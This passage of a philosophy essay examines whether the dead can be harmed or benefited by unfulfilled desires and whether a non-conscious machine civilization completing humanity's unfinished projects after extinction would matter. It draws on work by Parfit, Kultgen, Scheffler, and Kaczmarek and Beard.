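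David Boonin took another approach in a 2019 book on posthumous harm. In his example, Chris wanted for years to hear rock music on his fiftieth birthday but prefers easy listening by the time it comes. His friends play easy listening. Boonin held that if Chris had wanted rock regardless of his later tastes, his friends make his life as a whole worse in one respect. They do not make the rest of his life worse, because from then on he gets what he wants. On this view, the claim that they make his life as a whole worse sounds wrong only because we are thinking about the rest of it.

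Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, replies that some people will deny that Chris is worse off in any sense. Boonin's distinction cannot help with them, as Asker shows with a case where there is no remaining life. Alex wants the family to recite Maya Angelou's *Still I Rise* at Alex's funeral. After careful thought, Alex decides on Angelou's *On Aging* instead, and then dies, and the family recites *On Aging*. If both wishes count, the family has fulfilled one and frustrated the other, and reciting the poem Alex had rejected would have been just as good for Alex, which seems wrong.

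Asker compares Alex's first wish to a promise. You promise an artist that you will show her work in your gallery no matter what, and she later tells you that she no longer cares and you need not bother. The promise was unconditional, but she has released you from it. Asker suggests that abandoning a wish can similarly stop it from mattering to a person's well-being. Asker therefore adds a condition to the principle that unfulfilled desires are bad for people: the person must not abandon the desire before the time when the desired thing is supposed to happen. Dying does not count as abandoning a desire, so this principle still allows posthumous harm.

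Portmore had objected to this kind of principle in 2007, as part of an argument that no plausible desire theory allows posthumous harm. If Alex kept switching between the two poems, it would be arbitrary to count whichever one Alex wanted at the moment of death. The principle also seems to ignore how long and how strongly someone wanted something. Suppose a woman works towards a goal for decades and then drops it because of a sudden infatuation. It is hard to believe that the failure of the goal would not matter to her at all, while the failure of the infatuation would.

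Asker answers that the principle gives only a sufficient condition for harm, which leaves open whether abandoned desires count. One could also restrict it further to stable, long-standing desires. This is enough for Asker's purpose of showing that some posthumous harm exists. It doesn't establish how much good a successor could do, but it identifies the people with the best claim to benefit from one, such as the linguist, who for most of her life wanted the dictionary finished and still wanted it when she died.

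The harder objection is that people can lose a wish without changing their minds or dying. Heathwood supposes that Brandt's son forgot about roller coasters because he hit his head. The son did not abandon his wish, yet it still seems that we can ignore it on his birthday. Boonin, too, saw no reason why losing a desire involuntarily should differ from giving it up. But in a case of Asker's, Andy chooses a poem for his eightieth birthday, and a few days beforehand a stroke leaves him unable to have desires about anything as complicated as poetry. It does seem that his family should still read the poem he chose.

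Perhaps the difference is that Brandt's son recovers and lives a full adult life, in which new wishes replace the old one, whereas nothing has replaced Andy's wish. If that explains our reactions, death resembles the stroke more than the bump on the head, because the linguist never came to want something else instead of the dictionary.

### Ten hours yesterday or one hour today

Another reply is to accept that it was bad for Brandt's son not to ride the roller coaster, and to use another of Parfit's cases to explain why we still feel free to ignore it. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, not knowing whether he has already had his operation. Surgeons must perform it without anaesthetic, and afterwards they give patients a drug that makes them forget it. His nurse knows that he is one of two patients but not which. Either he had ten hours of agony yesterday, or he will have one hour of agony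 later today. Most people in his place would hope they had the ten hours yesterday, although that means more pain in their lives.

Parfit gave a second version without the drug. The patient remembers being in pain yesterday but not for how long. Either he had five hours of pain and it is over, or he had two hours and has one more to come. Most people would again prefer more pain, provided it was all in the past.

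People seem to discount harms that are in their past. If an unfulfilled desire is bad for a person at the time she has it, Brandt's son was harmed in his childhood. At fifty he can ignore that harm, as the patient can ignore yesterday's operation. The theory can then count his childhood wish without implying that he should visit a theme park.

Heathwood worries that even if this argument shows posthumous harm is real, it may also make that harm irrelevant to any decision. If past harms have no bearing on what anyone should do now, then neither does the harm of burying a man who wanted a cremation, because that harm also lies in the past.

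But Heathwood also doubts that the discount applies so widely, and *Reasons and Persons* gives good grounds for the doubt. We are nearly indifferent to our own past pain but not to the past pain of people we love. Parfit imagines himself as an exile who learns that his dying mother faces months of terrible pain. The next day he hears that she has in fact already suffered those months and died. On the view that past suffering does not matter, he should be greatly relieved. Parfit is sure that he would be almost as distressed as before, even if he also learned that she had a month free of pain before she died.

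Parfit also said that the bias towards the future does not apply to events that give us pride or shame. Someone who would rather have been in pain yesterday than be in pain today can still think that a disgrace matters just as much once it is over. The success or failure of a life's work seems more like a triumph or a disgrace than like an hour of pain.

Anyone who compares the plain ending with the faithful successor is, like the exile and unlike the patient, judging how other people's lives went. Most of what is at stake for those people is whether their efforts achieved anything. Time bias therefore gives her little reason to disregard the dead. But if past harms to other people matter, then the harm to Brandt's son matters at least a little, and the reply no longer explains why we ignore his wish. Asker's distinction explains this better, because it treats the wish he outgrew as no longer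 relevant.

### When the benefit comes

If fulfilling a wish can benefit someone who no longer has it, when does she benefit? If you want a drink while you are drinking it, you clearly benefit then. But desire theorists disagree about when you benefit if the wish and its object come at different times.

In 2013 Dorsey argued that a fulfilled desire benefits a person only at times when she has it. Many people accept desire theories because they think nothing can be good for someone if she doesn't care about it. It would be odd to think this and also say that something benefits her at a time when she doesn't want it. The benefit must therefore come at the time of the desire, even if what she wanted happens later. Pitcher and Feinberg needed this view of timing.

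Eden Lin objects, and Choo agrees, that nobody receives a benefit until all the conditions for receiving it have been met. An academic whose university will approve her application for tenure next month does not have tenure today. Likewise, Gary at 21 has not got what he wanted, because he is still years away from living in Japan. The objection has some force, since people do not usually think they have what they want until it happens. But some things are true of a person before the events that make them true, as Pitcher's example of the penultimate president showed. Defenders of the antemortem view have to say that having a desire that will come true is more like being the penultimate president than like having tenure.

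Baber, who rejects the existence requirement, argued in 2010 that a person benefits from a fulfilled wish at the time the wished-for event happens, even if the person is dead by then. Even if one accepts that the dead can benefit, wishes about the past are a problem for this view. Heathwood describes Fabienne, a new fan of the Los Angeles Dodgers, who learns that the team played in the 2018 World Series and wants them to have won, but they lost. On Baber's view, the loss was bad for her in 2018, when she did not care about baseball. The view could even imply that a person can benefit before being born.

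Frugé, in *Value After Death*, holds that a person need only have been alive at some earlier time to have well-being at a given time. One argument for this uses the example of a business that fails in stages. Its owner, Aggie, an agricultural entrepreneur, is on holiday on a remote island. From Friday to Sunday the business loses its funding and contracts, but no news reaches the island. On Sunday a shark kills Aggie. On Monday regulators ban one product after another, which destroys the business. Frugé thinks it arbitrary to say that the losses up to Sunday harm Aggie when they happen but Monday's do not.

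Dorsey's view does not have this arbitrary implication. It implies that each loss, Monday's included, is bad for Aggie during the time when Aggie wanted the business to succeed, whether the loss happens before or after Aggie's death. The case is a better argument against people who think that unfelt harms occur when the harmful event does, but make an exception for the dead.

Frugé's other argument is about death itself. Dethora dies of cancer at 80, after a life worth 90 units of well-being. With a cure, Dethora would have lived to 100 and had 130 units. Frugé argues that if nobody has any well-being after death, then both lives are worth nothing once the twenty lost years are over, and the early death is no longer bad for Dethora. Frugé compares the lives to two cups that held different amounts of water until it all evaporated. But we can compare things that are over. Last year's harvest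 was bigger than this year's, even after people have eaten both. Dethora's actual life can likewise be worse than the longer one without either still having value for Dethora now.

To explain how well-being could last beyond death, Frugé now leans towards treating it as something a person makes, like a work of art. In one example, a composer writes a rule that turns the temperatures in various cities over the next five hundred years into notes, and dies just as the rule is finished. The piece still seems to grow for five centuries. The faithful successor would complete human works in much the same way. But a piece of music can change without being good for anyone, so the example does not explain how a benefit in the year 3000 could be good *for the linguist*.

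Duncan Purves proposed in 2017 that the person benefits over the time of the desire and the time of its object taken together, but not at either time separately. The benefit might occupy a divided time, as a football match occupies two halves with a gap between them. Choo finds this puzzling, because part of the match takes place in each half. Choo also points out that someone who enjoyed only the first half did not enjoy herself over both halves. If that is right, someone who had a desire only at the earlier time did not have it over the combined time either. For the dead, part of the combined time also falls after they have ceased to exist.

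In the same year, Lin suggested that the benefit comes at the time of the desire or the time of its object, whichever is later. Fabienne's disappointment would then belong to the time when she became a fan, as it should. For wishes about the future, however, the later time is that of the object, so if the person has died by then, this view also places the benefit at a time when nobody exists to receive it. Lin therefore offered a modified version that requires the person to exist at the time of the benefit, which rules out posthumous benefit.

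The forum post *whether to care about the desires of the dead* questions requiring this kind of overlap, because what overlaps with you in time depends on what counts as you, which is vague. If a person is a series of momentary selves, even milk that arrives tomorrow comes too late to benefit the self who wants it today. This is a fair worry about making so much depend on where a person ends, but it would not help the linguist under Lin's modified view, because she no longer exists in the year 3000 wherever we draw the boundary.

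Choo proposes that a fulfilled wish about the past benefits a person when she has it, but a wish about the future never benefits her if she no longer has it when it comes true. This explains the cases of both Helen and Gary, and it satisfies Dorsey's principle as well as Lin's. It also implies that the dead never benefit from wishes about the future. But Gary lost interest in Japan, so his case shows only that fulfilling an abandoned wish may be worthless. To reach the same conclusion about the dead, Choo has to rely on Lin's principle about conditions, which defenders of the antemortem view reject.

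Suppose that the linguist forms her wish for a complete dictionary in 2026 and keeps it until she dies in 2060. Humanity dies out, and machines finish the dictionary in 3000. If her wish is of a kind that bears on her well-being, the views imply the following:

| View | Does she benefit? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the desire (Dorsey) | Yes | 2026 to 2060 |
| Time of the object (Baber) | Yes | 3000 |
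| Well-being after death (Frugé) | Yes | From 3000 onwards |
| Both times together (Purves) | Yes | 2026 to 2060 and 3000, as one divided time |
| Later of the two times (Lin) | Yes | 3000 |
| Later time, if she still exists (Lin's modified version) | No | – |
| Concurrentism | No | – |
| No benefit from lost wishes about the future (Choo) | No | – |

On the first five views, the ending with the faithful successor is better for the linguist than the plain one. These views differ mainly on when she benefits. On Dorsey's view, the year 3000 contains nothing good for anyone, while on Baber's, something good happens to the linguist that year. If concurrentism is true, finishing the dictionary is worth nothing to her, and the same holds for every other wish that the successor fulfils after its holder has died.

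## From 2016: how much fulfilment after death could add up to

If finishing the dictionary benefits the linguist, how long the successor lasts hardly affects the size of the benefit, since it has to finish the dictionary only once. But people also want things done repeatedly. Chan (2023), in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, recalls a Buddhist grandmother who lit incense and prayed every morning before photographs of dead relatives. Suppose that one of those relatives wanted this, and that each morning's incense did him a tiny amount of good. A successor that continued the practice for a billion years would light incense for him about 365 billion times. Aristotle thought that anything that reaches the dead is slight, but he was not considering repetition on this scale.

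### Van Gogh's fame

Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, used the size of posthumous success to argue that nothing can benefit the dead. Vincent van Gogh, Emily Dickinson and the singer Nick Drake were lonely and unhappy, and despaired because almost nobody valued their work. They badly wanted people to appreciate it, and after they died, vast numbers of people did. If this success benefited them, Bramble argued, their lives were not so unfortunate after all. But we still think their lives were unfortunate, and tragic partly because fame came so late.

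One could reply that these artists wanted success while they were alive, not fame after death. Another reply is that posthumous benefits are real but always slight. Bramble admits that this would defeat the argument, but cannot think of a principled reason to believe it.

As with Scarre's painter Vin Gough, even a fairly large benefit might not make up for such a miserable life. Bramble's argument is most persuasive if we assume that every new admirer adds to the benefit. Millions of people have admired the paintings for over a century, so the total would be huge.

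### Rosa and the cult

Kultgen (2022), in *Posthumous Repugnancy*, makes the problem worse by using harms that are individually tiny. In the example, Rosa achieves all her goals and dies contented at a hundred. She has only one wish about what happens after her death, and it is not a strong one. She wants people to say only good things whenever they speak of her. Almost everyone soon forgets her, but her neighbours think she was the Antichrist and start a cult whose members speak ill of her every day. The cult lasts for thousands of years, and nobody ever says anything good about her.

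Kultgen's argument is as follows:

1. If posthumous harm is possible, each slander harms Rosa a little.
2. Harms add up.
3. If a person's well-being is far enough below zero, she had a life not worth living.
4. So if the cult lasts long enough, Rosa had a life not worth living, although she had an excellent life until the day she died.

Kultgen calls this result Posthumous Repugnancy, after Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with superb lives. Kultgen thinks we should reject the idea of posthumous harm rather than believe this about Rosa. Placing the harm within her lifetime does not avoid the problem, because her life would then stop being worth living as soon as she formed a weak wish about her reputation.

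### The same sum for a benefit

Heathwood presumes that posthumous harm and posthumous benefit are either both possible or both impossible, so we can change Rosa's case from one of harm to one of benefit. Suppose a gardener wants someone to remember him every year on his birthday, and a successor does. Let his life be worth 70, one unit for each year he lived, and let the first act of remembrance add 0.001. These numbers are invented only to show how the total depends on the way the acts add up.

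| Years of remembrance | Every act worth the same | Each act worth 0.999 of the one before | Only the first act counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.001 |
| 70,000 | 70 | just under 1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | just under 1 | 0.001 |

If every act is worth the same, the acts equal the gardener's whole life after 70,000 years. After a billion years they are worth more than 14,000 such lives. On Frugé's picture of well-being as savings, the successor would still be adding to the gardener's savings. A man whose life was so miserable that it was worth −70 would, after a little more than 70,000 years of remembrance, have had a life worth living. This is as hard to believe as the conclusion about Rosa.

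If each act is instead worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, the total after *n* acts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which approaches 1 but never exceeds it. More than 99 per cent of the benefit comes in the first five thousand years.

The ceiling depends on how fast the acts lose value. If each act were worth 0.99999 times as much as the one before, the ceiling would be 100, which is more than the gardener's life was worth. If instead the second act were worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much as the first, and so on, the total would have no ceiling, but it would still be only about 0.02 after a billion years.

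### Can a wish come true more than once?

Rosa wanted people to say *only* good things about her, so perhaps the first insult frustrated her wish and the later ones made no difference. Kultgen agrees that some wishes can be frustrated only once. If you want a package to arrive by three o'clock today, it either does or doesn't. But a wish for your friends to be honest with you seems different, since they can frustrate it many times.

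Kultgen's main argument compares two men, Michael and Dwight, who want equally strongly for their partners to be faithful. Over five years, Michael's partner kisses someone else once, while Dwight's partner cheats on him fifty times in a long love affair. Neither man finds out or feels any effect. If unfelt harm is possible, Dwight has surely suffered more of it. This could be because his wish was frustrated more often or to a greater degree, or because he had many similar wishes. Kultgen argues that whichever explanation is right, the harm to Rosa can grow in the same way.

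This shows that repetition can make an unfelt harm worse, but not that fifty betrayals are fifty times as bad as one, or that the harm can grow without limit. Some things that come in degrees have a maximum. For example, suppose that how far Rosa's wish is frustrated depends only on the proportion of remarks about her that are unkind. That proportion reaches 100 per cent on the cult's first day. The proportion can't be all that matters, because then one insult followed by silence would be as bad for her as a thousand years of insults. But Dwight can be worse off than Michael even if the harm to Rosa has a limit.

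The answer also depends on the kind of wish:

- **Wishes that one event fulfils.** The linguist wants a complete dictionary, and another man wants his relatives to cremate him. Once this has happened, there is nothing left to do. A second proof of the mathematician's conjecture might be more elegant, but she already has what she wanted.
- **Wishes for something to stay a certain way.** The painter Clyfford Still wanted a single museum to keep all his work together indefinitely. Timmerman (2022), in *David Boonin*, reports that he got his wish about thirty years after his death. We could count a century in the museum as one fulfilment or as 36,500 daily ones, but how we count cannot change how much good it does him. If the benefit grows, it must depend on how long the paintings stay together, and the second thousand years may matter less than the first.
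- **Wishes for something to happen repeatedly.** The gardener's wish is of this kind, but a great deal depends on what he had in mind. If he wanted people not to forget him, a few centuries of remembrance might be plenty. Only someone who wanted the ceremonies to continue for as long as possible has a wish that the billionth ceremony helps to fulfil.

A single event can fulfil most of the wishes that most plausibly benefit the dead when fulfilled, such as the linguist's and the mathematician's. These are strong wishes about a life's work, whereas Rosa's wish is weak and becomes important because it is fulfilled repeatedly over thousands of years. So one could conclude that repeated ceremonies do very little for the dead and still think that finishing the dictionary does a lot for the linguist.

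### Accepting the conclusion about Rosa

Many philosophers accept Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, so a defender of posthumous harm might accept Kultgen's result as well. Kultgen offers two intuitions against accepting it. In the first, Will has had a wonderful life and expects to die within hours. It would be unreasonable for him to fear that a long series of small posthumous harms will mean his life was not worth living, though a thirty-year-old could reasonably fear that the next seventy years will turn out that badly. In the second, Rosa is told at thirty that she can prevent the slanders only by dying now and giving up seventy excellent years. It would be absurd for her to do so.

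Kultgen adds that philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion because it follows from claims that seem even harder to deny, such as that "better than" is transitive. The claim that posthumous harm is possible was already controversial, so it is easier to give up.

This is a good case against accepting the result. But both intuitions concern harms that outweigh an entire good life. Will could reasonably fear a smaller harm, such as his heirs breaking up a collection he spent forty years assembling. Someone who shares Kultgen's intuitions can still believe this would be bad for Will.

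### The Century of Ecstasy and the Drab Eternity

Another reply is that no amount of posthumous harm could outweigh a good life. Philosophers call this kind of ranking lexical priority, because a dictionary likewise orders words by their first letter before considering the second. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) defended a similar claim by comparing two futures he might have. The Century of Ecstasy would give him another hundred years of extremely high quality, and the Drab Eternity would give him an endless life whose only good things were muzak and potatoes. He thought that no number of drab days could be as good for him as the century, even though each day would be worth living.

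Kultgen objects that this kind of priority implies too much. It would make three seconds of ecstasy better than twenty drab years, and the slightest harm that someone feels worse than an infinite series of terrible posthumous harms. It would also permit you to ignore a dead man's will just to avoid the inconvenience of signing some papers.

Someone could agree with Parfit about the century but hold that only a whole excellent life has this priority, not three seconds of one. They would then have to deny that drab years add up in the ordinary way. A century contains about a billion periods of three seconds, so if value did add up that way and some number of drab years were as good as three seconds of ecstasy, a billion times that number would be as good as the century.

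Later in the essay, Parfit raised his own doubts about the view that losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, could make an outcome worse even if people gained many lesser goods. He noted a fairly smooth range from Mozart down to muzak, which makes it hard to say that the best things are worth more than any amount of the nearly best. He admitted that the view sometimes seemed crazy to him.

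### Comparing felt and unfelt harms

Perhaps we cannot compare felt and unfelt harms on a single scale. Kultgen replies that if posthumous harm makes a life worse in any way, it still accumulates and could make the life not worth living. That conclusion is premature, because without a common scale it is unclear how the slanders could outweigh Rosa's happiness. But her happiness could not outweigh the slanders either, which makes it hard to say, as most people want to, that her life was clearly worth living.

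The lack of a common scale would matter less when comparing the two endings. Everyone's experiences are the same in both, so the endings differ for the dead only in how many of their wishes come true. The faithful successor could still be better for them, but we couldn't say whether the improvement was large or small compared with the lives they had lived.

In his 2019 book, Boonin puts felt and unfelt harms on one scale, weighting them by how much the person wants to avoid them. If Rosa wants to avoid a certain slander twice as much as a certain headache, the slander is twice as bad for her. Timmerman calls this a principled way to handle trade-offs, while Chan thinks it gives too little guidance in hard cases. In the late 1700s, Paris moved the remains from its overflowing cemeteries to the Catacombs, where tourists now look at them. The dead would probably have objected, but the living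 clearly benefited.

Kultgen points out that Boonin's weighting doesn't prevent the result about Rosa, because thousands of years of lightly weighted slanders can still add up to a great harm. But this assumes we weight each slander separately and then add up the results. We could instead ask Rosa about the whole series. She might be willing to lose an hour of her life to prevent one day of slander, but no more than a month to prevent it forever. The endless series would then be about as bad for her as losing a month, and her life would still be excellent.

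Her answer might be a mistake, since people are bad at imagining very large numbers. But if her preferences determine how bad each slander is, they should presumably also determine how bad the whole series is.

### Do later slanders matter less?

The remaining replies are that each slander harms Rosa less than the one before, or that the total harm has a fixed limit. Kultgen objects that Rosa's wish keeps the same content and strength after she dies, and every slander frustrates it in the same way. If the ten-thousandth slander harms her less than the first, only its place in the series can explain the difference, so you could know everything else about a slander and still not know how harmful it was. With a fixed limit, one slander could harm her while an identical one after it did not.

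Kultgen supports the objection with a case about a living person. A salesperson moves to a new region every three months for thirty years. An old enemy follows and slanders the salesperson in each region, but the salesperson never finds out. If the first slander was harmful, the last seems just as harmful.

Thirty years of this covers only 120 regions. If each slander were 0.999 times as harmful as the one before, the last would still be almost 90 per cent as harmful as the first. We can't detect such a small difference by intuition, so our intuitions are a poor guide to what happens after a million repetitions.

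It is also not always strange for a thing's value to depend on its place in a series. If a poet wanted her poem to survive, the first surviving copy matters much more to her wish than the thousandth, even though the two are identical, because the first saves the poem from being lost.

Bramble makes a related claim about pleasure. Hedonists have to explain why a life of simple bodily pleasures doesn't seem very good, however long it lasts. Bramble's partial explanation is that a pleasure that brings nothing new adds nothing in itself to how well a life goes as a whole. If Mary enjoys her morning coffee exactly the same way each day, the enjoyment may help her get through the morning, but it doesn't in itself make her life better. If so, the same could be true of identical ceremonies for the dead, which would give Bramble a principled reason to think that some posthumous benefits stay small.

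Many people will think that Mary's coffee is worth a little every time. The claim is also less plausible for harms, because the hundredth identical headache seems as bad as the first. But if repeated harms kept their full weight while repeated benefits counted for less and less, a successor that praised the gardener a thousand times for every insult would eventually leave him with a life not worth living. It seems better to limit the weight of both repeated harms and repeated benefits.

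### Addition without limit

Adding up harms without limit also causes trouble when the victim is alive. Suppose that a billion people in a distant country insult Rosa every day of her hundred happy years, but she never hears of it and it never affects her. Feinberg thought that a libel about him among hundreds of distant strangers harmed him. If each insult is a small harm and such harms add up without limit, Rosa's life was not worth living.

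Rejecting posthumous harm solves this problem only if one also denies that unfelt events can harm the living, or limits how such harms add up. Bramble would readily deny that the living can be harmed this way, but that means saying that Nagel's betrayed man lost nothing. Anyone who thinks he did lose something needs a limit for the living, and can apply the same limit to the dead.

Kultgen's argument therefore gives us good reason to reject unlimited addition, but it does not refute posthumous benefit. Parfit likewise did not conclude from the Drab Eternity that a drab day is worth nothing. Kultgen could answer that we already know a drab day has some value, whereas the value of posthumous events is in dispute. That is a fair reply, and someone only slightly inclined to believe in posthumous benefit might reasonably give up the belief because of Rosa. Defenders also need to explain where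 the limit comes from, and the strength of the wish is a natural candidate. Rosa cared much more about her projects than about what people would say after her death, so it would be odd if frustrating the weaker wish could outweigh everything else she had wanted and got.

With such a limit on how much each dead person can gain, the total gain is limited too, because the number of dead people stops growing after extinction. A successor that lasted a billion years might therefore do little more for the dead than one that lasted ten thousand, as long as both had time to finish what people had left undone. The total could still be large because so many people have lived and died. Chan notes that the dead and future people together vastly outnumber the living.

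## From 1978: extinction, past sacrifices and unfinished projects

Jonathan Bennett's *On maximizing happiness* (1978) rejected a common philosophical explanation of why extinction would be bad, that it would prevent happy people from existing. Bennett argued that only the good or harm done to actual people counts, whether they live now or in the future. If a couple have a miserable child, a real person suffers, but if they decide not to have a child who would have been happy, nobody has missed out. On this view, the happiness that later generations would have had is no reason to regret extinction, so Bennett looked to the past for a reason instead.

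Bennett still wanted humanity to continue. He wrote that it would be a shame if the story stopped soon, because it has been exciting and has "some long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete". According to *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen, 2023), Bennett raised the possibility of a duty to finish important business, but ended up treating his attitude as a personal preference.

A non-conscious civilization has no happiness to add to the world, but it might complete some of those endeavours, so Bennett's reason to regret extinction seems more likely than most to count in favour of the faithful successor. However, we usually want a story to go on partly because we care what happens to the characters, and in this case they are all dead.

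### What depends on people living after us

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks his audience to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few people would say that this doesn't matter because they won't be there to see it, and that many would lose interest in what they were doing. Someone looking for a cure for cancer would have reason to give up, because a cure may be decades away and even one found tomorrow would help people only briefly.

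The asteroid also kills everyone's children and friends, which might explain the whole reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years. No one has to die early, but no new generation will follow. Scheffler finds it plausible that people in such a world would sink into apathy and despair, and might enjoy even books, food and sex less. Yet people don't treat the fact that everyone now alive will die as a catastrophe. He concludes that, in one respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

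Scheffler considers the objection that the youngest people in the infertile world might dread the end of humanity only for selfish reasons, since they would have nobody to look after them in old age. He replies that, if so, they could face it calmly as long as someone had programmed robots to care for them, which he finds incredible. But these robots only keep the last people comfortable, so his reply doesn't address how people would feel about machines that carried on human projects afterwards.

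In a footnote, Scheffler considers a closer case, in which a new species of nonhuman persons appears as humanity dies out. He thinks this might provide some consolation, depending on what the species was like and how its history was related to ours, but he doubts that it would seem as good as our own survival. The faithful successor's history could hardly be more closely related to ours, but it isn't clear that a civilization without experiences contains any persons.

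Scheffler separates a claim about attitudes from a claim about value. The claim about attitudes is that many things would matter less to us if we stopped expecting others to live after us. This gives no reason to prefer either ending, because people have the same expectations in both. The claim about value, which Scheffler thinks we also tacitly accept, is that many things really are valuable only if others do live after us. Suppose someone in the infertile world could take a drug that made her believe, falsely, that humanity would continue. She would not expect the drug to make her work worthwhile again, and she might think that caring about the work after taking it would be a mistake.

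If the claim about value is true, what follows humanity could affect how worthwhile people's work was while they were alive. Scheffler finds the claim hard to deny for projects like curing cancer, but is less certain about intellectual work, such as a historian's research on Bulgarian military history.

The claim also can't sensibly require an endless future. In the film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler accepts that the distant end of humanity doesn't trouble us in this way, and suspects that we don't know how to think about billions of years. For many projects, a simpler explanation is that humanity's eventual end doesn't undo the good they have done. A cure that helps people for ten thousand years has still done an enormous amount of good.

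If a faithful successor follows humanity, only one of the cancer researcher's two reasons for giving up still applies. The successor would have plenty of time to find the cure, but there would be no patients, so her research would succeed without helping anyone. The mathematician wanted a proof of her conjecture rather than a benefit to people who would live later, so the successor can still supply what she wanted.

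Traditions are harder to classify. Scheffler thinks people take part in them partly so that what they value will outlast them, and they hope that later generations will value the same things. On his account, valuing something means believing it valuable, treating it as a source of reasons and being open to emotions about it, such as grief at its loss. Machines might carefully hold a village's harvest festival every autumn, but if emotions require feeling, no one would value the festival as the villagers had.

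Scheffler also says that the survival of people we love makes the future seem less like a gathering of strangers and more like a party we had to leave early. In the ending with the faithful successor, no people remain, and machines keep things running.

### Sacrifices made for posterity

Scheffler is mainly concerned with what people value, whereas Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard argued in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) that ending humanity would wrong the dead. They imagined that everyone alive agrees to bring about human extinction. On some moral theories, an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody who exists at some time. The living have all agreed, and the people who would have come later never exist, so the decision seems to wrong nobody.

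One could reply that merely possible people have a claim to exist. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argued that the theories in question do not rule this out. Their argument about the past does not rely on such claims. It looks for the wronged among our forebears:

1. Many people in the past made great sacrifices for posterity, beyond anything morality required of them.
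2. They reasonably judged that these sacrifices would enable later people to achieve a greater good.
3. If someone makes such a sacrifice for your benefit, you wrong her by failing to promote the good that she made possible.
4. If humanity continues, future people can have good lives and achieve great things, which would make the past sacrifices more worthwhile. Extinction would prevent this.
5. So causing extinction would wrong the people who made the sacrifices.

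The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is supported by a case about a transplant. Jeff badly needs a new liver through no fault of his own. Michael, a stranger, gives him part of his own liver, which will shorten Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. It is hard to deny that Jeff has treated Michael badly, although the liver was a gift and Jeff had promised nothing.

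Toby Ord appealed to the past in a similar way in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Knutzen lists him with Kaczmarek and Beard among philosophers who think we should protect humanity out of gratitude for past sacrifices, or because we have a duty to make them worthwhile.

### Finneron-Burns's objections

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns criticised the argument in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). She thought it was unclear what counts as realising the benefits of a sacrifice, and she considered several points at which a sacrifice might become worthwhile. She also argued that wasting a sacrifice does not betray the person who made it, because trust requires an agreement and we have none with our ancestors. In her view, if you give your neighbours a million dollars hoping that they will save it for their children's education, and they spend it on a new kitchen, they have not betrayed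 your trust.

Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, reply that the neighbours do betray your trust, but may have an adequate excuse. Giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice for the neighbours too, and perhaps too much to ask. The relevant kind of trust is only the expectation that people will try to do what they ought to do. Kaczmarek and Beard also deny that there is a point at which a sacrifice becomes worthwhile. They argue that a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile, and that whether we have an obligation depends on how much difference we could make, how much we would have to give up and how well the burden fits what we are already disposed to take on.

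The verdict about the kitchen still seems strained. Most people who give money away without conditions accept that the recipients may spend it on something else. Jeff's case is more convincing because he recklessly destroys what Michael gave up ten years to provide. Humanity's case falls between the two. A soldier who died so that the children of her country could grow up in peace largely got what she wanted when they did, and it is less obvious that people living a million years later still owe her anything.

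Kaczmarek and Beard can answer that the soldier's wishes are not what matters, since they hold that the neighbours do wrong by disregarding the reasons that the sacrifice created, not by going against the giver's wishes. Their account is therefore a poor fit for the faithful successor, which does what people wanted. On this account, a civilization that forgot the soldier and gave billions of people good lives would respond better to her sacrifice than one that tended her grave forever.

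Finneron-Burns's other objection is about who benefits. Michael's gift was meant to help Jeff. If our ancestors' sacrifices were meant to benefit humanity as a whole, she argued, the benefit must be a longer existence for the species. If they were meant to benefit future people, Kaczmarek and Beard's argument assumes that coming into existence with a good life benefits a person, which many of the philosophers they hope to persuade may doubt.

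Kaczmarek and Beard answer the point about humanity as a whole with an example from Johann Frick. In it, each generation dies and vanishes without trace before the next is born. The species survives, but it has lost its history, its traditions and the relationships between parents and children. So humanity could benefit in ways other than lasting longer. The faithful successor is the reverse case, in which the history and perhaps some of the traditions survive but the species does not.

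Kaczmarek and Beard prefer the answer that future people benefit. They accept that coming into existence does not make someone *better off*, since she would not otherwise have existed. But her life can still be good for her, just as a life of unrelenting misery would be bad for her. If it couldn't, they say, it would be hard to explain why people born later are grateful to those who helped prevent a nuclear war. Many of these people would never have existed if the war had happened, so preventing it did not make them better off.

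In this argument, the good lives of future people matter because they make past sacrifices more worthwhile, and the people who made those sacrifices are the ones with the complaint. So the argument also doesn't assume a duty to create happy people for their own sake. This seems to answer the charge of begging the question, at least against anyone who accepts that a life can be good for the person who lives it.

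### Wrongs without harm, and who could commit them

Kaczmarek and Beard hold that wasting the sacrifices of past people wrongs them without being in any way worse for them. They therefore do not need the antemortem view or any other account of posthumous harm. Partridge also thought that the dead can be wronged but not harmed, and Feinberg found this combination hard to understand. But living people can also be wronged without being harmed. If you break a promise to drive a friend to the airport, and the plane he misses crashes, you have wronged him but left him better off.

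The faithful successor might therefore matter even if nothing can benefit the dead. But there is no wrong unless someone commits it. If an asteroid kills everyone, nobody has squandered anything, and in the plain ending nobody is left to do so later. If people caused the extinction, they did the same thing in both endings.

Perhaps the successor owes the dead something. Kaczmarek and Beard say that people who leave unfinished business to others expect them to be sensitive to moral reasons. A machine that completes a dictionary because its makers designed it to may be no more sensitive to such reasons than a bank's computer that makes a monthly payment. The successor must also be able to incur a debt. Jeff is indebted to Michael because the liver was good for Jeff. If a non-conscious civilization has no well-being, past sacrifices made it possible but did not benefit it, so it would not be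 indebted in the way Jeff is.

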